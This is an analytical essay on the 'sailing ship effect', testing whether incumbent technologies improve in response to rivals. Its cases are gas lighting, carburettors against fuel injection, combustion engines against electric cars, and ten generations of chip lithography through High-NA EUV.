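Collecting famous cases creates another problem. Suppose one old technology in ten happens to improve quickly near the end of its contest with a new one, for reasons unrelated to the threat. Among 200 contests, an author could then find 20 apparent examples of the sailing ship effect, since each includes a rival. The other 180 old technologies will mostly go unmentioned. So will technologies that improved just as suddenly without a rival, since nobody looks for them in a history of technological replacement. Cooper and Schendel's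 sample avoids some of this, because they didn't choose only industries with a late surge, but all seven industries were under threat, so they had no unthreatened ones for comparison.

Gas, arc lamps, filament lamps and Moore's tubes all competed within a period of about thirty years, and all of them improved. Whichever one improved in a given year, a historian looking back could easily name another that had recently become a stronger competitor.

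### Howells and the reply

Howells was responding to earlier writers who had made these claims, including Richard Foster, Nathan Rosenberg, Rothwell and Zegveld, and Utterback. The soda, gas and ice cases come from the books by Rothwell and Zegveld and by Utterback. Howells re-examined in detail two cases that others had treated as prime examples and found no deliberate acceleration of innovation in either. His shorter review of two more cases supported the same conclusion.

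De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021) made the main defence of the effect in *The 'sailing-ship effect' as a technological principle*. They partly agree with Howells, arguing that earlier scholars took the effect for granted and never properly defined or investigated it. In response, they studied contests between old and new technologies in depth and developed the idea into a structured tool of analysis. The standard examples in their other work are sail against steam, where their later statistics support the effect, and data cables with modems against optical fibre. Pearson's counter-example to Howells is the British gas mantle.

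The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Howells concluded that the effect is probably rare, and a few good examples would be compatible with that unless they came from a very small number of contests. Failing to find the effect in two or even four supposed exemplars shows that a case's reputation is a poor guide to whether the effect occurred, but it can't show that the effect never happens.

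The two tests also differ slightly, since only Howells requires makers to improve their product faster than usual. A firm that kept improving its product at the usual rate, but now with a rival in mind, might meet De Liso and colleagues' test but would fail Howells's. His test is more useful for forecasting how long an incumbent will last, because past trends already include the usual rate of improvement.

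### What a model can add

De Liso and Filatrella (2008) built the first formal model of the effect, in which research by both sides delays the new technology's overtaking of the old. They used a single set of parameter values. In their later version, whose performance equation appears in the first section, Filatrella and De Liso vary three parameters: how efficiently research spending improves a technology (γ), the highest performance the technology can reach (M), and the interest rate on money a firm borrows for research (r).

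Each firm keeps spending until one more unit of research earns back no more than it costs. For the incumbent, A, that point comes when

V × P_B / (P_A + P_B)² × γ × exp(−M / (M − P_A)) = 1 + r

where V is the total profit at stake in the market before research costs, P_A and P_B are the two performances, and γ, M and r are the incumbent's own values. The left side is the profit from one more unit of research, which depends on how much the unit improves the product and how much market share the improvement wins. The right side is the cost of borrowing that unit. A matching condition applies to the challenger.

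In most of the simulations, the challenger's ceiling is five times the incumbent's, but the challenger doesn't always win. When the incumbent's γ is 2.55, the challenger needs a γ of about 2 or more to take the lead. Below that, the incumbent stays ahead permanently, and a more efficient challenger pushes it to a higher final level, which is the sailing ship effect.

The interest rate can also decide the outcome:

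| Incumbent's interest rate | Challenger's interest rate | Incumbent's final performance | Challenger's final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.179 | 0.212 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| 5% | 25% | Equal to challenger's | Equal to incumbent's |
| 10% | 30% | Equal to challenger's | Equal to incumbent's |

If the challenger's developers have to pay more than the rates in the last two rows, they stop their research too early and it remains the worse technology, despite its much higher ceiling. Lenders who think the old technology is a safer bet could therefore help make that belief true by charging the challenger's developers more.

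In these runs, the incumbent's ceiling is 1 and the challenger's is 5. When both face an interest rate of 5 per cent, the incumbent stops at 18 per cent of its ceiling and the challenger at about 4 per cent. Research ends because it is no longer profitable, long before either technology reaches its physical limit. An old technology that has stopped improving may therefore be far from its limit, and could start improving again if the market grew or borrowing became cheaper.

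A stronger challenger can also reduce research on the incumbent. When both technologies convert research into performance equally well and the challenger's performance ceiling rises far above the incumbent's, the incumbent's final performance falls, because extra research wins back less of the market. The drop is under 1 per cent with these settings, but it shows that even a model designed to produce the sailing ship effect doesn't always produce it.

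Filatrella and De Liso's model shows that the effect is possible. It does not show how common the effect is, because they chose the parameters to explore the model and did not estimate them from data on soda works or gas companies. To estimate how often the effect occurs, researchers would need records that include incumbents that did nothing unusual, ideally covering every firm in an industry over several changes of technology.

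## Carburettors and petrol engines

The records for the carburettor industry come closer to what a good test needs than those for soda or gas light. Furr and Snow studied every firm that made car carburettors between 1979 and 1992, while electronic fuel injection was replacing the carburettor in new cars. This kept them from selecting only firms or products already famous for a late surge.

### How electronics entered the carburettor

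A petrol engine burns a mixture of air and fuel, and a carburettor makes the mixture by suction. Air on its way to the engine passes through a narrow throat, where it speeds up and its pressure drops. The low pressure draws petrol through a small hole called a jet. In the ideal case, the ratio of air to fuel by weight is:

air ÷ fuel = (throat area ÷ jet area) × √(air density ÷ fuel density)

Engine speed does not appear in this formula, so a simple device with no moving parts in the jet can supply roughly the right mixture at many speeds. But the areas are fixed, while air density changes with weather and altitude. In air that is 20 per cent thinner, the ratio falls by about 11 per cent and the engine gets too much fuel. Real carburettors also needed extra passages and valves for cold starts, idling and sudden acceleration.

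Electronic fuel injection uses a pump and electrically operated valves instead of suction. Sensors measure conditions in the engine, and a computer calculates how long each valve should stay open.

Engineers could put much of this equipment on a carburettor too. In a "feedback carburettor", a sensor measured the oxygen left in the exhaust, and a computer used the reading to adjust a rod that controlled the flow of fuel. The General Motors version could hold the rod in only two positions, so the computer switched between them ten times a second and varied the time spent in each. This kept the average mixture close to 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel, which provides just enough oxygen to burn all the petrol. The electronics raised the limit on a carburettor's accuracy, because it no longer depended only on the size of the holes.

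Makers had a strong reason to want that accuracy even without competition from injection. American emission rules were tightening, and the most effective catalytic converters worked well only near the 14.7 ratio. Chrysler fitted a feedback carburettor to some cars in California in 1979 and to cars in all fifty states in 1980, but not to trucks and vans, which faced looser rules. Fuel injection could also replace carburettors in trucks and vans, so the difference suggests that regulation did more than the threat of injection to bring electronics into Chrysler's carburettors.

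Cost mattered too. General Motors sold some Cadillacs with electronic injection in the late 1970s and found it hard to make the system affordable. It then used feedback carburettors in many of its cheaper cars during the 1980s.

### Retreat, borrowing or effort

Daniel Snow, who had been studying the carburettor's late improvement since at least 2004, attributes such last gasps to retreat and spillover rather than urgent investment. His explanation fits much of the carburettor's history. Injection reached luxury and sports cars early, while carburettors lasted longer in cheap cars, which are often small and burn less fuel. The average fuel economy of cars with carburettors could therefore rise without any change to the carburettors, so a fair comparison has to allow for the weight and power of the car. Feedback carburettors are a clear case of spillover, and CBS News' *When Does Your Product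 Need to Die?* reports Snow's view that injection technology extended the carburettor's run.

Snow also warned, in Rita McGrath's summary, that managers of an old technology are likely to mistake a last gasp for long-term health. A carburettor maker could have seen its average product improve every year while it lost the customers it would need in five years.

Snow's later work with Nathan Furr gave firms more credit. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow (2012) tested their argument on the full carburettor industry over twenty years and described firms' responses to fuel injection as "rational, active, and innovative". They attributed the last gasp to firms' efforts to "innovate, reallocate, and recombine". Reallocating and recombining resemble the retreat and spillover in Snow's earlier account. The later account mainly adds deliberate innovation, but it also treats the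 other two as managers' choices.

The version of this research published in 2024 separates firms that kept improving ordinary carburettors from firms that built hybrids of carburettors and injection. The researchers' own summary, INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, gives the main results:

| | Firms that extended the carburettor | Firms that built hybrids |
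|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carburettors | Improved faster than before injection | Improved more slowly |
| Main benefit | A better version of the old product | Better-performing hybrids and a cheaper switch to injection |
| Later position | A much smaller, more specialised set of customers | More likely to survive and switch successfully |

Together, these responses slowed the adoption of injection by about 25 per cent, or one year, and about 18 per cent of car models kept carburettors for an extra year. This implies that roughly 18 per cent of models were switching each year, a pace at which the whole change would take five to six years. An extra year therefore mattered a lot to a carburettor maker, though it was short for a technology about a century old.

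The best evidence here for deliberate acceleration is that the firms that stayed with ordinary carburettors improved them faster than the firms that also built hybrids. If borrowing from injection had been the main cause, we would expect the hybrid builders to have improved their ordinary carburettors fastest, since they knew most about injection. Perhaps they improved them more slowly because they had moved their best engineers to the hybrids.

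Retreat could also produce this result, because the firms with the fastest gains were those whose customers became fewer and more specialised. If those customers' cars suited carburettors well, average performance would have risen anyway. Regulation is another possible explanation. Technical advances that could save fuel in new American cars came at about 5 per cent a year between 1975 and 1990, but only 2 per cent a year over the next two decades, so carburettors improved while makers were improving most of the car. To isolate the effect of the threat from injection, researchers would have to compare engines of the same kind, under the same rules, that faced injection at different times.

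### Racing and retreating

Adner and Snow use hospital pagers as one example of retreating instead of racing to improve the old technology. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, reports that one-way pagers remained popular in hospitals because their low-powered signals worked better around medical equipment and interfered with it less. Pager makers did not have to match mobile phones' strengths. Before mobile phones, though, neither the makers nor the hospitals had much reason to notice that low power was worth paying for.

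Retreat is sometimes the only choice a firm can afford. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* describes another of Adner and Snow's cases, a maker of chip lithography equipment that had few resources after a restructuring and decided not to compete in the next generation. According to Adner and Snow's *Bold Retreat*, many firms that redouble their efforts on an old technology do improve it, but their customers may still leave.

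Carburettor makers first competed with fuel injection, then retreated to smaller markets. Carburettors disappeared from new cars and pickups in the United States in the early 1990s, but remained in lawnmowers, generators, some motorcycles and many light aircraft. Makers also kept developing them for motor racing. Performance Racing Industry's *Carb Evolution* quotes a supplier whose customers had mostly tried injection and didn't want to spend time tuning it. These drivers value carburettors partly because they are simple to adjust, which a comparison based only on fuel economy would miss.

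### What makers learned from hybrids

In their 2015 work on hybrids, Furr and Snow define "spillback" as knowledge that flows from the new technology to the current one. An oxygen sensor on a carburettor is an example. "Spillforward" occurs when a firm that builds a better hybrid then makes a better product in the next generation. Furr and Snow found both among carburettor makers that built hybrids.

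The finding of spillbacks seems to conflict with the later result that these firms' ordinary carburettors improved more slowly, but both can be true if the borrowed knowledge went mainly into the hybrids. Suppose a firm's ordinary carburettors score 100 on some measure and its hybrids score 110. If hybrids grow from none of its output to half, the firm's average rises from 100 to 105 even though its ordinary carburettors haven't changed. Whether the old technology improved then depends on whether we count the hybrids, which are feedback carburettors, as part of it.

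Spillforwards are harder to establish than spillbacks, because a good engineering firm may build good hybrids and good injection systems without one leading to the other. An earlier working paper by Snow adds to this concern. It found that firms doing forward-looking research were much better at using it in their current products, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Absorptive capacity* (2006). The firms that built the best hybrids may therefore have been the ones that already understood injection, which would partly explain their higher survival rate.

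Chrysler's engineers drew on the feedback carburettor when they designed electronic injection for the 1980–81 Imperial, a luxury car. The injection system was so unreliable that Chrysler dropped it, though the company had solved the problems by 1984. Practice with sensors and computers had helped Chrysler get started, but it still had to learn about injection by building it.

### Combustion engines and electric cars

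The combustion engine began as a minor challenger. When the US Census Bureau first counted motor vehicles in 1900, makers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 combustion cars, according to the Richmond Fed. By 1914 electric cars had lost nearly all their market share. When electric cars became a serious possibility again in the 1990s, makers of combustion engines had the most to lose.

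In *The legend about sailing ship effects*, Sick, Nienaber and colleagues (2016) looked for the effect in this second contest. They searched a worldwide database for patents on car propulsion first filed between 1985 and 2012, and grouped patents on the same invention into one "family" to avoid counting it several times. They found 62,422 families, of which 51 per cent concerned combustion engines, 33 per cent battery-electric cars, 14 per cent hybrids and 2 per cent fuel cells.

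| Period | Combustion engines' share of patent families | Battery-electric cars' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| Mid-1990s | About 60% | Nearly 40% |
| Mid-1990s to 2008 | 60–70% | Fell to about 20% |
| 2010–2012 | Below the electric share | About 50% |

Sick and colleagues interpret the middle period as a temporary sailing ship effect. California adopted a rule in 1990 to promote cars without exhaust emissions, and electric cars attracted much interest. Carmakers then put more effort into combustion engines. In 2008 they filed 2,445 patent families on combustion engines and 1,019 on battery-electric cars, but patenting on electric cars overtook patenting on combustion engines about two years later.

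The timing of the combustion patents fits the threat explanation badly. Their share grew while interest in electric cars was fading and makers were withdrawing some electric models. After 2008, when better lithium batteries made electric cars a more serious rival, the yearly number of combustion patents stopped rising. If the incentive to improve is strongest in a close race, as in Filatrella and De Liso's model, work on combustion engines should have increased most after 2008. Carmakers may have responded late to the alarm of the early 1990s, but showing this would require evidence from their plans and budgets.

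Sick and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate a response to electric cars from the effects of regulation and fuel prices. Both probably mattered. The California rule was part of a wider programme for cleaner cars, which gave makers a reason to improve combustion engines whether or not electric cars succeeded. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that carmakers put relatively more of their innovation into clean technology when fuel prices, including tax, are higher, and that a firm's past inventions influence what it invents next. A company with thousands of combustion patents would therefore tend to file more of them even without a threat.

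The search method may also have left out relevant evidence. When Sick and colleagues searched for patents on electric cars, they excluded any that mentioned hybrids, fuel cells or combustion engines. If they searched for combustion patents in the same way, they excluded those that mentioned electric cars. These are the patents most likely to show a maker borrowing from electric cars or explaining that it wanted to compete with them.

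How they classified hybrids also affects the result. They counted hybrids as new technology but noted that one common type, in which the combustion engine can drive the wheels directly, could count as old. Counting all hybrids as old would raise the old technology's share over the whole period from 51 to 65 per cent and would probably make its lead last longer.

Patent counts measure inventive activity, not how much engines improved, and patenting can grow long before sales do. Battery-electric cars led in yearly patents by 2010, but a few years later the world had only about 400,000 electric cars, compared with about 700 million conventional vehicles.

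### Did hybrid cars help or delay the switch?

*The hybrid dilemma* approaches this question with a simulation of the American car market from 1985 to 2070. It uses equations that biologists developed for species that compete or help one another. For two technologies, the standard form is:

growth of X = X × (a − bX − cY)

X might be yearly patents on electric cars and Y yearly patents on hybrids. The number a is the rate at which X would grow on its own, b is how much that growth slows as X gets larger, and c is the effect of Y on X. A positive c means hybrids hold electric cars back, and a negative c means they help. The model has separate versions for publications, patents, sales and other quantities, so hybrids can help electric cars in research while hurting their sales.

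That is roughly what happens in the simulation. Hybrids contribute knowledge about shared parts such as batteries and electric motors, but for most of the period they either take sales from electric cars or do nothing for them. On these figures, hybrids bring the switch to electric cars forward for a couple of decades and then make it harder to finish. Without hybrids, Americans buy about 500,000 electric cars in 2030 and 4.5 million in 2040, compared with more than 2 million and 6 million when hybrids are available. But sales without hybrids reach about 10 million a year by 2050, or 95 per cent of the market, and end up about 2 million higher than with hybrids.

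These projections come from a model presented at a conference in 2022, although the paper appeared online in 2025. They shouldn't be read as forecasts that later sales have confirmed. The simulation also assumes that past links between the technologies show how each affected the other. If cheaper batteries encouraged patents on both hybrids and electric cars, the model could count that as one technology helping the other.

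The same problem affects its evidence for the sailing ship effect. In the simulation, scientific research on combustion engines is lowest when there are no electric cars, as the effect predicts. This research also increases in a scenario meant to put combustion engines under pressure, which the paper treats as makers "trying harder". But that scenario raises economic growth as well as oil prices and taxes, and faster growth could increase research of every kind. Expensive oil also gives makers a reason to build more efficient engines, even without competition from electric cars.

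An incumbent firm that controls a new technology can also delay it without improving the old one. General Motors stopped developing its electric EV1 in the early 2000s, and *The hybrid dilemma* attributes this to the threat the car posed to the combustion-engine business.

Critics of hybrids worry about a subtler delay. In *The hybrid trap*, Suarez, Utterback and colleagues (2018) argue that most attempts to bridge old and new technologies fall short, and that firms need to think in terms of the new one. A carmaker that sees a hybrid as a better petrol car may learn a lot about motors but little about what buyers want from an electric car. In 2012 Toyota, known for its Prius hybrid, scaled back plans to sell a small electric car widely after misjudging its market. That could be a sign of the trap, or good judgement when batteries were expensive.

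Recent economic theory gives more reason for optimism about borrowing between rivals. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) models clean and dirty technologies that benefit from each other's advances. When knowledge flows between them, a clean technology that starts behind can catch up quickly, and the economy may not need a "big push" from government to move away from fossil fuels. However, this argument is about whole technologies rather than individual firms. A new entrant could use what hybrid makers had learned and take the market from them.

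The carburettor is the more encouraging precedent for makers, because feedback carburettors already had the sensors and computer that injection needed. Makers could also keep the old engine and put injectors where the carburettor had been, which was cheap and common in the 1980s. A hybrid leaves its maker with more to learn about electric cars. The maker gains experience with motors, batteries and controls, but can sell the car to people who have nowhere to charge one, and doesn't have to produce a battery large enough to power every journey.

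## Ten generations of chip-making equipment

A new technology can be better than the old one and still spread slowly because other products have to change first. Electric cars need places to charge, for example, whereas fuel injection used the same petrol as the carburettor. Adner and Kapoor used this idea in *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution* (2016) to explain why some new technologies replace old ones much faster than others do. They tested their explanation on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto computer chips. Some new lithography machines overtook the old ones within two years, and others never did.

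### What limits a lithography machine

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called a resist. In most designs, a lens focuses the pattern onto the wafer. The light changes the resist chemically, so chipmakers can strip part of it away and etch the pattern into the wafer underneath.

Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so buyers care most about resolution, the size of the smallest feature a machine can print. The formula is:

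resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, especially the mask and the resist. Makers can print smaller features by using a shorter wavelength, a bigger lens or a lower k1. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

"I-line" machines, launched in 1985, used light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres (nm, or billionths of a metre). At first they could print features of 500 nm, so k1/NA was 500/365, or about 1.37. Later models printed features of 350 nm, so k1/NA had fallen to about 0.96. Better lenses, masks and resists had made the features 30 per cent smaller with the same light. The most important advance was the phase-shift mask, which makes light waves from neighbouring openings cancel out where they would otherwise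 blur together.

The next generation used a wavelength of 248 nm. With k1/NA still at 1.37, it would have printed features of about 340 nm, only slightly smaller than those the improved I-line machines could print. Makers of the new machines could use better lenses and masks too, but chipmakers had less reason to switch quickly.

Bigger lenses also have a cost, because they make focusing harder. Depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can stray before the image blurs, follows a similar formula:

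depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

Here k2 is another constant. If makers had got the whole 30 per cent from a bigger lens, the depth of focus would have halved.

### Two factors and ten challengers

Adner and Kapoor studied all ten new generations of lithography equipment that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print smaller features at launch than the machines it was meant to replace. Buyers also wanted much the same thing throughout the period, since resolution alone explained 88 per cent of the variation in machine prices. Neither performance nor demand could easily explain why some generations replaced the older machines quickly and others failed.

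Their explanation has two factors. The **emergence challenge** is the problems in supporting products that must be solved before the new technology can reach its potential. The **extension opportunity** is the old technology's room to improve through better parts and supporting products.

If the challenger is ready to use and the old technology has little room to improve, the challenger should win quickly. The Mack Institute's *How to Build Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives the example of inkjet printers replacing dot-matrix printers. If the challenger still needs missing products and the old technology has a lot of room to improve, the old technology should last longest. If the challenger is ready but the old technology is improving rapidly, the challenger should win after a long contest. If the challenger isn't ready and the old technology has little room to improve, little should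 change until the missing products arrive, and then buyers should switch suddenly. Adner and Kapoor call this last case a "resilience illusion" because the old technology looks strong only while the challenger is held back.

A new technology can't replace an old one until its slowest supporting product is ready. Adner and Kapoor give the example of the hydrogen car. If a network of hydrogen stations will take decades to build, it makes little difference whether the fuel cell needs four more years of development or eight. This reasoning is better for showing that a replacement is not close than for predicting when it will come.

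To apply it to lithography, they interviewed 32 industry experts, most with more than twenty years' experience, and collected sales records and technical specifications. They measured three things:

- For the emergence challenge, they counted articles about mask and resist problems in a leading trade journal, up to five years after each challenger's launch. The average was 4.6 articles, and they rated any challenger above it as high.
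- For the extension opportunity, they compared the best old machine on sale when the challenger arrived with the best old machine sold afterwards.
- For the speed of replacement, they counted the years from the challenger's first sale until its yearly market share passed the incumbent's.

The earliest machines pressed the mask against the wafer (contact) or held it just above (proximity). Projection machines used mirrors to carry the image. G-line machines introduced glass lenses and printed one part of the wafer at a time. DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, and the number after it is the wavelength in nanometres.

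| Old equipment | Challenger | Emergence challenge | Extension opportunity | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Proximity | Low | Low | 2 |
| Proximity | Projection | Low | Low | 2 |
| Projection | G-line (436 nm) | Low | Low | 5 |
| DUV 193 | DUV 193 immersion | Low | Low | 4 |
| G-line | I-line (365 nm) | Low | High | 7 |
| I-line | DUV 248 | High | High | 11 |
| DUV 248 | DUV 193 | High | High | 11 |
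| DUV 193 | DUV 157 | High | High | Never |
| Projection | Electron beam | High | Low | Never |
| Projection | X-ray | High | Low | Never |

When both factors were low, replacement took about three years on average. DUV 248 took eleven, mainly because no suitable resist existed when it went on sale in 1988. The old resists absorbed too little of the new light to react properly. Chemists had to find a new resist that was sensitive enough to react but didn't react just outside the pattern. Conference papers on the problem first appeared in 1984 and peaked in 1994. Sales of the machines took off as the number of papers declined. The new machines also needed lasers instead of mercury lamps, and different materials for lenses and masks.

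DUV 193 immersion, by contrast, could use existing masks and resists. It put water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens the light's wavelength by a factor of about 1.44, from 193 nm to 134 nm. That is shorter than the 157 nm of DUV 157, so chipmakers could get a better result without waiting for DUV 157's difficult new masks and lenses.

X-ray machines had severe mask problems too. An X-ray mask had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas a G-line mask could be five or ten times larger and was therefore easier to make accurately. The usual mask materials didn't work with X-rays, and the replacements weren't rigid enough.

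Electron beams need no mask, but they draw the pattern line by line and could take up to ten hours per wafer. This was a weakness of the machine itself, so the emergence challenge only partly explains why electron beams failed. Pease notes that engineers used them to draw lines less than 100 nm wide in 1960, and concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. The optical generations are clear exceptions. I-line light had a wavelength only 16 per cent shorter than G-line light, but I-line still replaced G-line. Pease's rule may be more useful when buyers would have to replace most of their manufacturing process as well as the machine.

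### How strong the evidence is

The four cases in which both factors were low were also the four fastest replacements. If the ratings were unrelated to speed, the chance of this would be 1 in 210. That is a strong result for such a small study, provided the ratings are sound and don't depend on how long replacement took.

The rating for extension opportunity probably depends on how long the old technology lasts. Suppose two old technologies both make their smallest features 4 per cent smaller each year. If a challenger replaces the first after 3 years, its features will have shrunk by about 12 per cent. If the second lasts 11 years, its features will have shrunk by about 36 per cent. Adner and Kapoor's method would give the second a much larger extension opportunity, even though both improved at the same rate. Slow replacement could then cause a high rating instead of resulting from it.

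They recognise that they measured how far the old machines improved, not how far the machines could have improved. They defend this by pointing out that the experts agreed about the technical obstacles in each generation. The obstacles were often plain from the design, as with contact and proximity machines, which had no lens to enlarge. Projection machines improved little even though they remained dominant for years after electron-beam machines went on sale in 1976, so long survival did not always produce a high rating. But the experts knew how each contest had ended when they gave their opinions, which may have affected what they remembered as an obstacle.

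The low emergence rating for G-line machines is debatable. *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, an earlier article by Kapoor and Adner in Semiconductor Digest, describes significant challenges in developing the machines' lenses and a new type of resist. Changing the rating to high would leave three cases in the fast group. They would still be the three fastest, but G-line would become a challenger that won in five years despite a difficult start. The earlier article also gives slightly different times, such as six years for I-line and twelve for DUV 248, but the overall pattern is the same.

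The "resilience illusion" has the least support. Adner and Kapoor expected a long delay followed by a sudden switch, but neither electron beams nor X-rays ever took over. They argue that G-line exposed projection's weakness by replacing it in five years. That fits the idea that projection had lasted because its earlier rivals were weak, but it doesn't show that a delayed technology takes over quickly once its problems are solved, which is the more useful prediction.

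Adner and Kapoor also compared each challenger with every other technology that held at least 10 per cent of the market when the challenger was launched. This added ten rivalries, and explaining the results again required both factors. The main weaknesses remain, because the added rivalries involve the same challengers in the same industry, and extension is still measured after the event.

### Three ways to extend old equipment

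Adner and Kapoor compared the best machine available at each date, so retreat can't explain the improvements they measured. The best machine doesn't improve just because buyers stop using the worst ones. Adner and Kapoor found three other routes to improvement.

The closest example of the sailing ship effect was the "last gasp" of the older G-line technology. Nikon launched the first I-line machine in 1985, but Canon concentrated on G-line machines with larger lenses and launched its own I-line machines only when it could improve G-line no further. G-line's performance improved rapidly for six years, and I-line overtook it in 1991. Some chipmakers encouraged such improvements because they preferred a better version of the old machine to the cost of converting a production line.

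The timing and Canon's deliberate choice make this better evidence than most of the older industrial cases. But Canon and Nikon had both entered the industry in the early 1980s and were already improving their lenses rapidly, so Canon would probably have improved its G-line machines somewhat even if nobody had launched I-line. Its research budgets from before and after 1985 would help show how much of the burst was a response to I-line.

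Spillover from new technologies was the second way old ones improved, as it had been for carburettors. DUV 157 needed lenses with a high concentration of calcium fluoride, because other materials absorbed too much of its light. Research on those lenses helped makers produce better lenses for DUV 193. DUV 157 never won a significant share of the market, so one of its main effects was to improve the technology it was supposed to replace. Research on resists for shorter wavelengths also improved the older resists.

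Adner and Kapoor call the third route a "last resort". Chipmakers, equipment makers and their suppliers planned progress together through published roadmaps. In 1991 they expected DUV 248 to reach its limit at 250 nm by 1996, when DUV 193 would take over. But DUV 193 was late because its resist wasn't ready. The industry moved research money back to DUV 248 and revised its expected limit to 150 nm in the 1997 roadmap and 130 nm in the 1999 one. DUV 248 reached 130 nm in 2001, as planned. This required k1/NA to fall from about 1.01 to 0.52, a much larger improvement than the one that took I-line from 500 to 350 nm.

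This is almost the opposite of the sailing ship effect. The old technology improved quickly because the challenger was not ready, and many of the people improving it would have been happy to switch. Someone looking only at DUV 248's progress could easily have mistaken it for a response to a serious threat. The difference matters for forecasting, because a last gasp suggests that the challenger is already usable, while a last resort suggests that it still has serious problems.

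Improving old machines as a last resort when new ones are late can also delay the new ones further. Money spent on DUV 248 was not available for DUV 193, and each improvement to the old machines raised the standard the new ones had to meet.

### Why experts misjudged the limits

Forecasts made before the 1991 roadmap had also set the limit too early. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced them back to the late 1970s, when experts calculated that optical lithography would reach its limit at features of about 1,440 nm and expected X-rays or electron beams to take over. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 to find out why the forecasts were wrong.

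The experts had used the right formula. They assumed that k1 was about 1.0, NA could not go much above 0.167, and wavelengths below about 240 nm would be impractical. The table shows how the result changes when the wavelength stays at 240 nm and k1 and NA take values the industry later achieved.

| NA | k1 | Smallest feature at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 1.0 | About 1,440 nm |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 nm |
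| 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 nm |

The limit falls to a sixth of the original estimate with the same light. Henderson reports a k1 of 0.5 only for research settings. Factories were at about 0.8, which would give a limit of 384 nm.

The limit on NA looked especially secure, because two separate arguments led to it. Projection machines used mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to build mirror systems with an NA above 0.167. Chipmakers also wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to allow for error. With k1 at 1.0 and k2 at 0.5, this requires:

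0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA

The wavelength cancels, and NA comes out at 0.5/3, or 0.167 again.

Both arguments failed within a few years. G-line machines replaced the mirrors with glass lenses, which Nikon and Canon then made much larger than experts had thought possible. Chipmakers meanwhile learned to keep wafers flatter and better focused, until they could work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. Replacing the 3 in the equation with 1 raises the highest usable NA to 0.5. Much of the apparent physical limit came from how well chipmakers could run their factories at the time.

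Henderson argues that experts mistook current performance for an absolute limit because years of small improvements had made their assumptions hard to see. People who believe an old technology is nearly finished will put their money into its rivals, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If everyone had done the same, optical lithography might have stopped improving, and the experts' forecast would have seemed correct.

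Experts were still making the same mistake when Henderson wrote. They put the limit at about 200 nm, which meant that leading chipmakers would need a replacement within three or four years at the industry's rate of progress. DUV 248 later reached 130 nm. We can't estimate how often such forecasts fail from one industry, especially one chosen because its old technology lasted unexpectedly long. But this case does show that a forecast can rest on a correct physical law and still use badly wrong numbers.

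Henderson disagrees with Adner and Kapoor about why X-ray lithography failed. Henderson gives more weight to the steady improvement of optical machines, which forced X-ray developers to aim for ever smaller features. SemiWiki similarly blames mainly the false assumption that optical machines could not make features smaller than 250 nm. Adner and Kapoor give more weight to the unsolved problems with X-ray lithography itself. The two explanations are hard to separate because optical machines kept improving while developers worked on X-ray masks.

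The studies also define replacement differently. Eight of Adner and Kapoor's ten challengers count as optical lithography in Henderson's sense. By her definition, chipmakers never abandoned the old technology between 1972 and 2009, even though Adner and Kapoor count seven times when a new generation became dominant. Someone who bet on optical lithography in general would have done well throughout, but a specialist in mirror systems for projection machines would have had to start again in the early 1980s.

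### Extreme ultraviolet

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of DUV 193's. Glass absorbs this light, so EUV machines focus it with mirrors. Resor describes an industry roadmap in which optical lithography would end after 130 nm features and one of four candidates, including EUV, would print 100 nm features. He adds that the plan "didn't last long".

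The industry's 1999 roadmap still listed up to five options for 100 nm and required at least one to be ready for production as early as 2002. Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* objected that no equipment maker could afford to develop them all, and that the planners had underestimated how far existing methods could go. It was right about existing methods; according to SemiWiki, chipmakers reached the generation they call 14 nm with the older optical ones, although such names no longer give the size of any particular feature. In 2007 Kapoor and Adner still described EUV as a candidate for the next generation, and warned that its progress would depend on masks and resists as well as the machines.

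EUV eventually entered mass production. The forecasters who backed it were right that chipmakers would need a much shorter wavelength, but they expected the change far too early. Most of the other candidates on their lists never became standard production methods, so even a correct prediction that optical machines would reach a limit would have been a poor guide to which challenger to fund.

EUV now competes with "High-NA" machines, which use the same light but raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55. This makes the smallest features 40 per cent smaller if k1 stays the same. According to *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026), ASML confirmed in July 2026 that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume processor made with these machines. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) adds that Intel uses the $380 million machine for only some of the chip's layers.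 The proportion of working chips is about the same as with ordinary EUV machines, which need several steps to print the same layers.

A chipmaker can therefore keep its ordinary EUV machines and accept the extra steps, much as Canon's customers could keep buying G-line machines. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that four customers were running ten High-NA machines by September 2026, and that further adoption depended mainly on whether customers could justify the cost. Larger masks may affect that calculation. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports that ASML expects them to make High-NA 40 per cent more productive, but not until seven years after Intel's first shipments.

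## Transformers, the designs they displaced and the designs that challenge them

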